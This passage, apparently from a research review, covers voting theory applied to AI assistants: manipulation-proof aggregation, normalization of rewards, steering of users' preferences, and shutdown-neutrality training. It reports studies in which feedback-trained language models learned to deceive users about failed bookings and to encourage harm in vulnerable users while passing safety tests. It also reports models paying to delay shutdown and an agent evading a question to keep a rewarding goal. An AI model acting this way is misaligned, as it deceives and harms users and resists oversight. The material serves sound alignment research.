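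Randomization partly avoids these impossibility results. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn rankings into a lottery over options. The only such rules that nobody can manipulate are random mixtures of unilateral schemes, where only one person can affect the result, and duple schemes, where only two options, fixed in advance, can win. If the rule must also never select an option that everyone likes less than another, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one person with fixed probabilities and selects that person's first choice.

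Those rules use only rankings. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that numerical reports allow nothing better, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The proof assumes that there are at least three options, that voters compare lotteries by expected utility, and that each voter has a single favourite. The rule may use every detail of the reported utilities, but it must select an option for certain when every voter likes it best. Under these assumptions, random dictatorships are the only rules that nobody can manipulate.

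The proof starts with two voters whose favourites are j and k. If the second voter reports that j is almost as good as k, the rule must put nearly all the probability on j and k. Otherwise that voter would do better by naming j as their favourite too, which would make j certain to win. The division between j and k can't depend on how the first voter scores the other options, because that voter would then report whichever scores made j more likely. Similar steps show that the division is the same for every pair of favourites, so each voter has a fixed share. Finally, if a third option had some chance of winning, its probability would have to fit inside each voter's share at once to keep both voters honest, and the total would exceed 1. For larger groups, the proof treats two voters as one and repeats the argument.

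Dutta and colleagues write every utility function with a best value of 1 and a worst value of 0, as in range scaling. The rule can then transform these numbers in any way, including rescaling them to a variance of 1 or keeping only the ranks. Hylland's theorem therefore covers range, variance and rank scaling.

A random dictatorship removes the incentive to misreport, but it can leave everyone much worse off than a compromise would. In the example above, the draw selects A's favourite with probability 0.55 and B's with probability 0.45, so the expected value is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The middle plan is better for both, at 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, but the draw never selects it. Dutta and colleagues describe a larger case in which 1,000 voters all have different favourites but share the same second choice, which also has no chance of being selected.

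Small relaxations don't change much. For voters who can't discern utility differences below some minimum size, Dutta and colleagues construct another rule that nobody can manipulate. But as that minimum shrinks to zero, all such rules approach random dictatorships wherever they converge. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to rules that select sets of options instead of single ones.

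### Voters who don't know what others want

These theorems concern rules under which honesty is a voter's best policy whatever the others report. A weaker requirement is that honesty be best on average for a voter who is unsure what the others want. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 that variance scaling meets this requirement. Armstrong reports the result on the condition that a voter doesn't know the others' preferences, and a short calculation shows why that condition matters.

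Suppose A knows nothing about B, so every pair of plans seems equally likely to be nearly tied. Let uᵢ be A's true value for plan i and rᵢ the scaled value that A reports. The chance that the report decides between plans i and j is proportional to the reported gap, and deciding it is worth the true gap to A. With n plans, the expected benefit of a report is therefore proportional to

Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ) = 2n² · Cov(r, u)

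where Cov(r, u) is the covariance, which measures how closely the report follows the true values. Variance scaling gives every report a variance of 1. Among reports with the same variance, the covariance is largest when r is exactly proportional to u, apart from an added constant, so A does best by telling the truth. Range scaling only keeps r between 0 and 1, and A then does best by giving 1 to every plan better than the average and 0 to every plan worse.

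| A's report | Benefit under range scaling | Benefit under variance scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (true) | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 105 | 92 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 92 | 80 |

On either scale, the lie that won A the decision is the worst of the three reports for a voter who doesn't know the other voter's values. It helped A only because A knew B's values.

The result can hold even if A isn't completely ignorant. Suppose A thinks the chance of a near tie between plans i and j is proportional to pᵢpⱼ, where p assigns each plan a probability. Honesty is still best if the rule uses the same probabilities to compute the variance. For this to work for everyone, their beliefs about which plans are in contention must match those built into the rule. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that using variance scaling between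 people requires one set of probabilities for everyone. They reply that combining the preferences of people with different beliefs already requires this, because otherwise society's preferences can't both be coherent and follow unanimous wishes. That is a reason to build a single set into the rule, but people may still hold different beliefs when they decide what to report.

Once voters know who the leading candidates are, variance scaling encourages them to distort their scores severely. Smith studies a similar rule, under which the squares of a voter's scores must add up to 1. In a large election with two frontrunners, the best vote gives about 0.71 to the preferred frontrunner, −0.71 to the other and 0 to everyone else. A voter who likes both frontrunners and loathes a third candidate therefore scores the third above the less-preferred frontrunner. Under range voting, the best vote also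 gives the frontrunners the highest and lowest scores, but the voter can still score everyone else freely. With three candidates, a range voter never needs to reverse their true order of preference.

Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, has strongly warned the AI researcher Abram Demski against variance scaling on similar grounds. Voters' beliefs about the likely result differ widely in practice, and Quinn thinks this makes strategic voting particularly bad under variance scaling compared with other normalizations. Strategic voters turn range scaling into approval voting, where each voter accepts or rejects each option, and approval voting works fairly well. Quinn's warning is informal, but Smith's calculation supports it for large elections with good polls.

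A household or small team sharing an assistant is a different case, because its members may know some of each other's votes. Smith simulated a range vote in which one of three voters knows one of the other votes, and the remaining vote is random. This voter values the candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. Scoring the middle candidate honestly gives an expected result of 0.844, while a score of 1 gives 0.835 and a score of 0 gives 0.836. The best score Smith found, 0.58, gives 0.851, so misreporting gains the voter less than 1%.

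Other theorems show that people can still gain by misreporting when they don't know each other's preferences. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) study people who know only how likely the others' preferences are. They require a rule to be efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would give someone a higher expected payoff without giving someone else a lower one. Such a rule must maximize a weighted sum of payoffs with fixed weights. Unless one person has all the weight, someone with no more than half of it gains by reporting 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, whatever their true payoffs. So the only efficient rules that reward honesty are dictatorships, even when people's preferences are correlated.

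Range scaling stretches everyone's report to run from 0 to 1, which removes that lie, but people can still misstate how much they value the options in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2009 result by Börgers and Postl for two people who rank three options in opposite orders, each unsure how much the other likes the middle one. A and B are in this situation, and honesty and efficiency conflict there too.

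The theorem doesn't count against Cotton-Barratt's claim. Under variance scaling, a person's weight changes with each report, so the rule isn't efficient in Kikuchi and Koriyama's sense, and an inefficient rule may still reward honesty. Kikuchi and Koriyama also cite Kim (2017), who found a rule that rewards honesty on average and achieves more total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone. When people are uncertain about each other, a rule can therefore make some use of strengths of preference and still reward honesty, which is impossible under Hylland's stricter requirement.

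### Teaching a shared assistant

In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the assistant, because both want the same thing. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the game to several people. Each person first demonstrates a task, and the assistant then acts to maximize the sum of the rewards it has inferred, so a demonstration works like a vote. If people care little about the demonstration itself, Gibbard's theorems apply. Any deterministic method that gives each person a best demonstration regardless of what the others do must then either let one person determine the result or allow only two possible results.

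Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-6 grid whose squares have three features. One demonstrator valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. This demonstrator did best by behaving honestly when the other valued only the first feature, but did better by misleading the robot when the other valued only the third.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), examines robots that match the average of the behaviour they have seen. A demonstrator can bring the average to a chosen point by overshooting it by as much as the others fall short. If one person sets a heater to 16 degrees and the other wants 20, the other can get it by setting the heater to 24. The best overshoot can be computed in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent misreporting. People who rate a language model's answers could exaggerate in a similar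 way.

Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case. Pranksters sent it extremely racist messages, and within a day it was including racist comments in its own messages. The researchers argue that the pranksters would have behaved differently if Tay had learned from their work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for them.

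The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Let β be how much a person cares about the direct result of their demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and each person and the robot makes a single choice. A person then loses at least β by giving a dishonest demonstration and gains at most M by changing the robot's choice, so lying never benefits them if β is greater than M. In a task with many steps, the robot's behaviour can be worth more than M in total, so the same argument needs a larger β. In the grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest when it cared more than about 100 times as much about the demonstration as about everything the robot did afterwards. Smaller values of β still help. With three voters who each vote for one of three options, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share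 of manipulable preferences from 1/3 to 1/9.

But honest demonstrations show only what each person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. The same is true of the middle plan for A and B.

To learn people's lower choices, the robot can let each person act repeatedly and carry out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose actions in order of preference. An action earns 1 point for being someone's first choice, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the robot picks an action at random with probability proportional to its points. With M actions, the best possible total value is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the method's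 expected total. This guarantee assumes a common scale on which each person's values add up to 1, similar to the one Sen offered as an alternative to range scaling. No demonstration could confirm that assumption.

### Who can manipulate an assistant's scale?

The theorems of Gibbard, Satterthwaite and Hylland don't apply when an assistant combines several reward hypotheses about one person, because reward hypotheses, like moral theories, can't misreport their values. The theorems apply to the people who supply the evidence. They are harmless if one person with stable goals supplies all of it, because that person should be the dictator. They matter when several people supply evidence, or when one person expects to want something different later. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, has the same motive as A to overstate her case.

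Even if people can't lie, others may still try to persuade them. On the range scale, an adviser working only for A could get A's favourite plan chosen by convincing A that the middle plan is worthless. A's report would then be honest, so no safeguard against misreporting would detect a problem.

The assistant can also change the option set. Arrow's theorem and Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem are relevant here. Neither involves lying, so both apply to hypotheses as well as to people. They imply that any acceptable scale of the kinds they cover lets other options affect the comparison between two plans, as plan v did on the range scale and the wasteful copies of w did under the Borda rule. An assistant that recomputes its scale can therefore change which plan wins by finding another plan that nobody would choose.

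Recomputing the scale can even reward the assistant for finding useless plans. Suppose A and B are two hypotheses about one person, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the assistant discovers a fourth plan worth 0 under A and −1 under B. Discovering this bad plan raises the assistant's best score on the recomputed range scale from 0.65 to 0.78. The effect has no limit under variance scaling with a mean of zero. If one plan is good and the other n − 1 are equally bad, the good plan scores √(n − 1), so the assistant can raise its score from 1.7 to 10 by increasing the number of plans from 4 to 101. The top Borda score also grows with every added plan. Fixing the option set in advance removes this incentive, though the scale then can't adjust when a plan becomes unavailable.

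Finally, none of the four theorems covers steering, where the assistant changes which hypothesis ends up counting or what the people it serves want. All four assume that preferences are fixed. A rule that nobody can manipulate may even give the assistant more reason to steer. With A and B as two people again, an assistant that maximizes the range-scaled sum gets 0.65 from the middle plan. If it persuades B to share A's tastes, it gets 1 from A's favourite, a gain of about 0.35. Under a random dictatorship, its expected score starts at only 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.51, so the same persuasion gains it about 0.49. Compensating payments would cancel both gains, but A could still gain by reporting 1, 0, 0.

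## Experiments with agents that can influence their own goal

The gains from steering calculated so far are for an agent that finds its best policy. Real systems learn by trial and error, so they may miss these gains or find others. Researchers have looked for steering in agents on small simulated grids and in language models that learn from simulated users. They have also measured how people change after talking to commercial chatbots.

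### The career choice on a grid

In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues turned the career story into a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square per turn. The board is four squares wide and three high. The money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and the stethoscope directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. As before, the money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent reaches determines which reward function applies. Until then, each function has a probability of 1/2.

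The agent used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect after each action in each state. The environment had 36 states, because the agent could be on any of twelve squares and its belief could be "banker", "doctor" or "undecided". An episode ended when the agent took the money or the stethoscope, walked into a wall or used up ten turns.

Armstrong and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. They compared a standard agent with one that used the counterfactual repair, where the default policy was to go to the mother. They judged both agents by what the mother would say.

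| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

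In the first setting, the mother gives the same answer in every episode, so asking her reveals nothing. But the banker function counts in full only once the agent has asked, so the agent takes four extra turns to ask her. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions.

In the second setting, asking either parent would leave the agent with the doctor function and a score of at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, the banker function still counts at half weight, which makes the money worth 5 to it. The agent therefore doesn't ask and takes the money, even though the money is worthless according to the mother's answer.

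The learning process in the third setting is unriggable but influenceable. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, which saves two turns, or 0.2 points. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. If the parents always agree, the agent no longer makes this mistake, and both agents ask the father and have an expected score of 5.2.

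All of these scores can be calculated by hand. The experiment shows that a simple learner can reach them without being given the strategy, but it is only weak evidence of how often larger systems would do the same.

### The same grid with the banker's rewards divided by ten

Armstrong and colleagues didn't vary the scale of the rewards. The figures in this part are a new calculation on their grid, not experimental results. With the whole banker function divided by 10, the money is worth 1 and each turn costs 0.01. An agent that takes the money without asking then expects

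½ × (1 − 0.01) + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.445

Going straight to the stethoscope has the same value.

| Setting | Route | Original rewards | Banker function divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | 0.445 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask the father, take the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | 0.445 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the father, take the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
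| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 0.95 |

After normalization, the agent asks when both parents would say "doctor", because asking is worth more than not asking. It had refused before only because half of a large banker reward was worth more than all of a small doctor reward.

Making the two prizes equal doesn't stop the agent from asking the pointless question. When the mother would say "banker", asking her is worth 0.95, while going straight to the money is worth 0.445, so the agent gains about half a point by settling which function counts. Full range normalization leads to the same behaviour. The worst an agent can do under either function is wander for ten turns and score −1. If −1 is rescaled to 0 and the best attainable score to 1, taking the money without asking is worth 0.74, asking the father and taking the stethoscope 0.89, and asking the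 mother and taking the money 0.96.

The agent also still prefers the nearer parent. With the banker function divided by 10 and all four combinations equally likely, asking the father is worth 0.835 and asking the mother 0.725. The father is closer whichever reward function is correct, so rescaling the functions can't make asking the mother better.

### Training an agent to have no preference

Another approach is to train away the agent's preference for one outcome over another. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) apply this to the shutdown problem in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want an agent that pursues its task well but has no preference about how long it runs before shutting down.

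Their agents collect coins on a grid. In the main example, a run ends after four turns unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row and can't tell the runs apart. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9.

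Dividing by m normalizes the reward so that the best result for each length scores 1. On its own, this would only make the agent indifferent between lengths, so an agent that always pressed the button would do as well as any other. The other factor rewards variety. In the second run, it is 0.949 if the agent repeats the first run's length and 1.054 if it doesn't. Over two runs, an agent that always picks the same length and collects the best coin earns 1.949, while one that picks at random earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as it can within whichever length it picks.

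Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it picked. After 131,072 runs, the ten agents trained this way averaged 0.9945 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Ten agents trained on coin value alone averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.9364 for usefulness, and they pressed the button almost every time.

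A designer may not know m for a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues also tested what happens without the division. They fixed the value of the coin for one length at 1 and varied the value of the other from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. The best values therefore need to match only roughly, although an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length about 89% of the time.

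A common scale makes outcomes comparable, so an agent that finds two of them exactly equal will switch to whichever one gains a small bonus. Neutrality training is instead meant to give the agent a separate ranking for each length, with no common scale across lengths. In theory, such an agent never accepts a worse result at every length to make one length more likely. An assistant with a similar attitude to reward hypotheses would not accept a worse result under every hypothesis to change which one ends up counting. But these experiments trained only for neutrality about length, which anyone can observe, and it is much harder to check what a person has come to want.

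Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their language-model results, so they reran those experiments. The October 2026 summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Each prompt offers a choice of when to shut down and how good the delivered work should be. Neutrality rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained only on the score of the work. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that performance is measured relative to length, so an agent that shuts down early can still get a full score.

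A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where it would score 9. The model can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score only 1 with an early shutdown or 7 with a late one. A neutral agent would decline because this lowers the score in both cases, even though it raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50.

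The new reward lowered the acceptance rate by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with training on the score alone, but the trained models still accepted in 66% to 93% of their answers. They had learned to choose at random between lengths, but this only partly carried over to refusing to pay.

### Language models trained on approval

In the gridworld, researchers wrote down both reward functions and the rule for choosing between them. Nobody writes these down for a language model trained on users' reactions, but the model can still raise its score by changing how users react. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that simulated users had rated thumbs up or down.

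- In therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the model learned to give it.
- When a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

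The smoking case is closest to steering an undecided person. A simulated user who tries the harmful thing enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gains by getting the user to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users were easy to exploit. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged harm only with them. It behaved well with everybody else, and its results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. An average over all users would hide this kind of steering.

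These conversations involved no real users and lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The study therefore doesn't test the long-term influence that Carroll's theorem concerns.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained two versions of a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions and tested them against the original on real users of a live product, with at least a million prompts for each version. The milder version raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the stronger one by 28%. The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reactions don't show whether the chatbot served users' existing wishes better or made users easier to please.

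### Measured changes in people

Other studies measured people before and after they talked to an AI system, mostly without training the system to influence them.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to push high ratings down and low ratings up. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less likeable or convincing than a neutral one.

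Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The neutral conversations do little to control for this, because ratings there already averaged close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. The sample was also small and young. The study shows that steering can work, but the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the study doesn't show that an assistant would learn to steer.

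A chatbot can also shift people's priorities without being told to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text written by AI. On a standard values questionnaire afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, or a third to a half of a standard deviation. It had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI.

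Longer use may have more lasting effects. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a study with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT about randomly assigned topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, the researchers asked the 981 people in the final sample whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

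| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Steering would produce this kind of shift, towards something the assistant can easily supply. People whose feelings the chatbot validated more also chose AI more often afterwards, although that is only a correlation. But the study doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to cause the shift. In the same researchers' shorter experiments, people rated AI as more supportive after trying it than they had expected, so they may simply have found out that they liked it. The study also relies on what people said they would choose, and more than half of the 2,539 who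 enrolled did not reach the final sample.

Sometimes the system's estimate changes along with the person's behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender system learned from how users responded to the campaign and rearranged their feeds, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that this lasting effect came more from changes in the recommender than from lasting persuasion by the campaign. Someone looking only at engagement could mistake it for a change in what users wanted.

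### Remedies that researchers have tried

None of these experiments with real or simulated users tested normalization as a remedy. Thornley's division by m comes closest, but it equalizes scores across run lengths rather than across the things a person might want.

Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, in amounts up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

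A common scale might help in the smoking case. Users who give in rate later replies more highly than users who hold back, and giving both groups' ratings the same best value would cancel that advantage, as it did for Bob. A common scale would do little in the therapy setting, where the model trained on a thumbs up or thumbs down from every user. Those labels already had the same range, and the model still learned to encourage drug use because a thumbs up was poor evidence of what was good for the user.

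Telling people that a chatbot is trying to influence them has had mixed results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was pushing without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. A warning at the start did less in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where more than half of the participants still picked a sponsored product after learning that the chatbot would promote certain items. Pointing out each tactic as it occurs may work better than a single warning, but the two studies used different tasks.

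Disclosure makes people harder to steer, but it doesn't change what the system gains by steering them. A chatbot that used such an interface and kept learning from its users could be rewarded for tactics the interface misses, much as the booking model got past its filter.

*Constructive Alignment* would instead limit the change itself. When nobody can observe preferences directly, it suggests comparing what a person would choose in one fixed situation after using the system and what the same person would choose there under a baseline policy. The result would depend on the timing of the comparison. Rahman's participants showed a clear shift right after the conversation but not one task later, while the ratings in Teng's study were still shifted after two weeks.

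## Experiments that combine several reward functions

Researchers have built variance scales and rank-based scales into learning systems to combine several goals fairly, not to prevent steering. In all of these studies, designers or raters fix the goals in advance, and the system cannot change them. The results therefore show how a scale treats competing goals, but not whether it would stop an assistant from steering between them.

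### Moral theories that vote inside an agent

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents that divide their credence between two moral theories, each with its own reward function: utilitarianism, which here counts everyone harmed, and deontology, which counts only the harms the agent causes. They tried two ways to make each theory's influence proportional to its credence alone.

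In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step it votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent takes the action with the highest total after each theory's votes are weighted by the credence in that theory. The theories train against each other, each to maximize its own reward.

In variance voting, the theories can't choose their votes. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual compromise policy, and let μ_i(s) be the average of Q_i over the actions in that state. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

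Σ_i C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where C_i is the theory's credence and σ_i² is the variance of Q_i across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. This is variance scaling with a mean of zero, and its option set is the actions available in those states.

The test worlds are small grids based on the trolley problem, the runaway-train case described earlier, with X people on the main track, where X is between 1 and 10, and one bystander on the other. One variant adds a middle course. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley (a reward of −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Another variant adds a "doomsday" action that is the worst available under both theories.

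| Situation | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One bystander against X people | Follows the theory with more credence, whatever X is | Diverts more readily as X rises |
| Middle course available | Almost never takes it | Takes it when the credences are close |
| Doomsday action available | Behaves as before | Diverts much less often |

The result of Nash voting doesn't depend on X because each theory puts all its votes on its favourite action, however weak its preference. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved some votes and X began to affect the result. Compromises also appeared occasionally when the theories trained without knowing which opponent they faced. Similarly, people who know each other's preferences exaggerate their own.

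A simplified calculation shows how much the doomsday action distorts variance voting. It counts only the choice at the switch and draws X evenly from 1 to 10. With ten people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. Utilitarianism assigns doomsday a value of −300 and deontology assigns it −10, so adding doomsday increases the spread of utilitarian values far more and raises the threshold to about 78%. Range scaling with doomsday included would give a threshold of 77%.

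Another variant shows a danger in using best attainable values. The agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. Ordinary Q-learning values an action as though the same theory will also choose the next one. Utilitarianism therefore voted strongly for the lie, because its value for lying assumed that the push would follow, but it often lost the later vote on pushing. The agent then lied without pushing the man, an outcome that neither theory favored. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by valuing each action according to what the compromise policy would actually do next.

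The variance scale can also fail to settle, because it depends on which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally probable theories where taking either of two routes produces variances that favour the other, so the agent keeps switching. They raise a similar worry about Nash voting, which they didn't test: a theory might gain by creating high-stakes situations for its rivals so that they use up their votes. They also considered drawing a theory at random, but an agent that draws at every step will eventually act on a theory with only 0.1% credence.

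Ecoffet and Lehman set the credences by hand and left the study of agents that revise their own credences to future work. The same problems of scale have since come up in training language models, where the goals come from raters or scoring programs instead of moral theories.

### Why preference training ranks answers by Borda count

In standard preference training, people say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer x a single score r(x), whoever is judging it. It uses the Boltzmann model of mistakes, in which people choose x over y with probability F(r(x) − r(y)), where F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if the raters have different aims, the scores rank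 answers by Borda count.

Suppose raters compare every pair of m answers equally often. Let p(x, y) be the share who prefer x to y, and set p(x, x) to 1/2. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a small penalty, with weight λ, that keeps the scores from growing without limit. At the minimum, a small change in any score makes no difference, which gives for every answer x

(1/m) Σ_y p(x, y) = λ · r(x) + (1/m) Σ_y F(r(x) − r(y))

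The left side is the average win rate of x. The right side is the same strictly increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. When each rater has a consistent ranking, the win rate equals 1/2 plus the average Borda score divided by 2m, so the reward model's order is the Borda order.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of raters value three answers differently. The last two columns add the results that range and variance scaling would give.

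| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Win rate | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Preference training puts B first, although A's average value is more than twice B's and a majority prefers A to each of the others. B wins because 90% of raters prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the majority's choice among the faults that preference training inherits from the Borda count.

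The win rate follows the average value when disagreement affects every answer in the same way, but not when a few people care a great deal about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants, even though the few users who need them lose far more than the others gain.

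No other way of processing the comparisons can fully solve this. Suppose everyone values answer x at 0, while half the raters value y at 3 and half at −1. The comparisons split evenly, and y has the higher average. If the two halves instead value y at 1 and −3, the comparisons still split evenly, but x has the higher average.

Raters can also exploit the Borda order. In the table, the 60% who love A can make it win by claiming to prefer C to B. If they all do this, the win rate of B falls to 0.40. A would still win if only slightly more than a tenth of all raters lied. Here the lie happens to produce the answer with the highest average value, but raters with worse aims could use the same trick.

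Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested mixed aims on a public dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the comparisons for the opposite aim, so that the models could not infer from the question which aim applied. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and counted how often each one scored a jailbroken answer, in which a chatbot is tricked into giving harmful help, above a safe refusal.

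| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

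The last two rows use the paper's proposed remedy, which predicts a spread of scores for each answer. The spread is wide where the aims conflict, so judging each answer by the low end of its spread avoids answers that one aim rates as terrible. This method is more a way to be cautious than a way to combine the aims fairly. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

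### Lost value and near-copies

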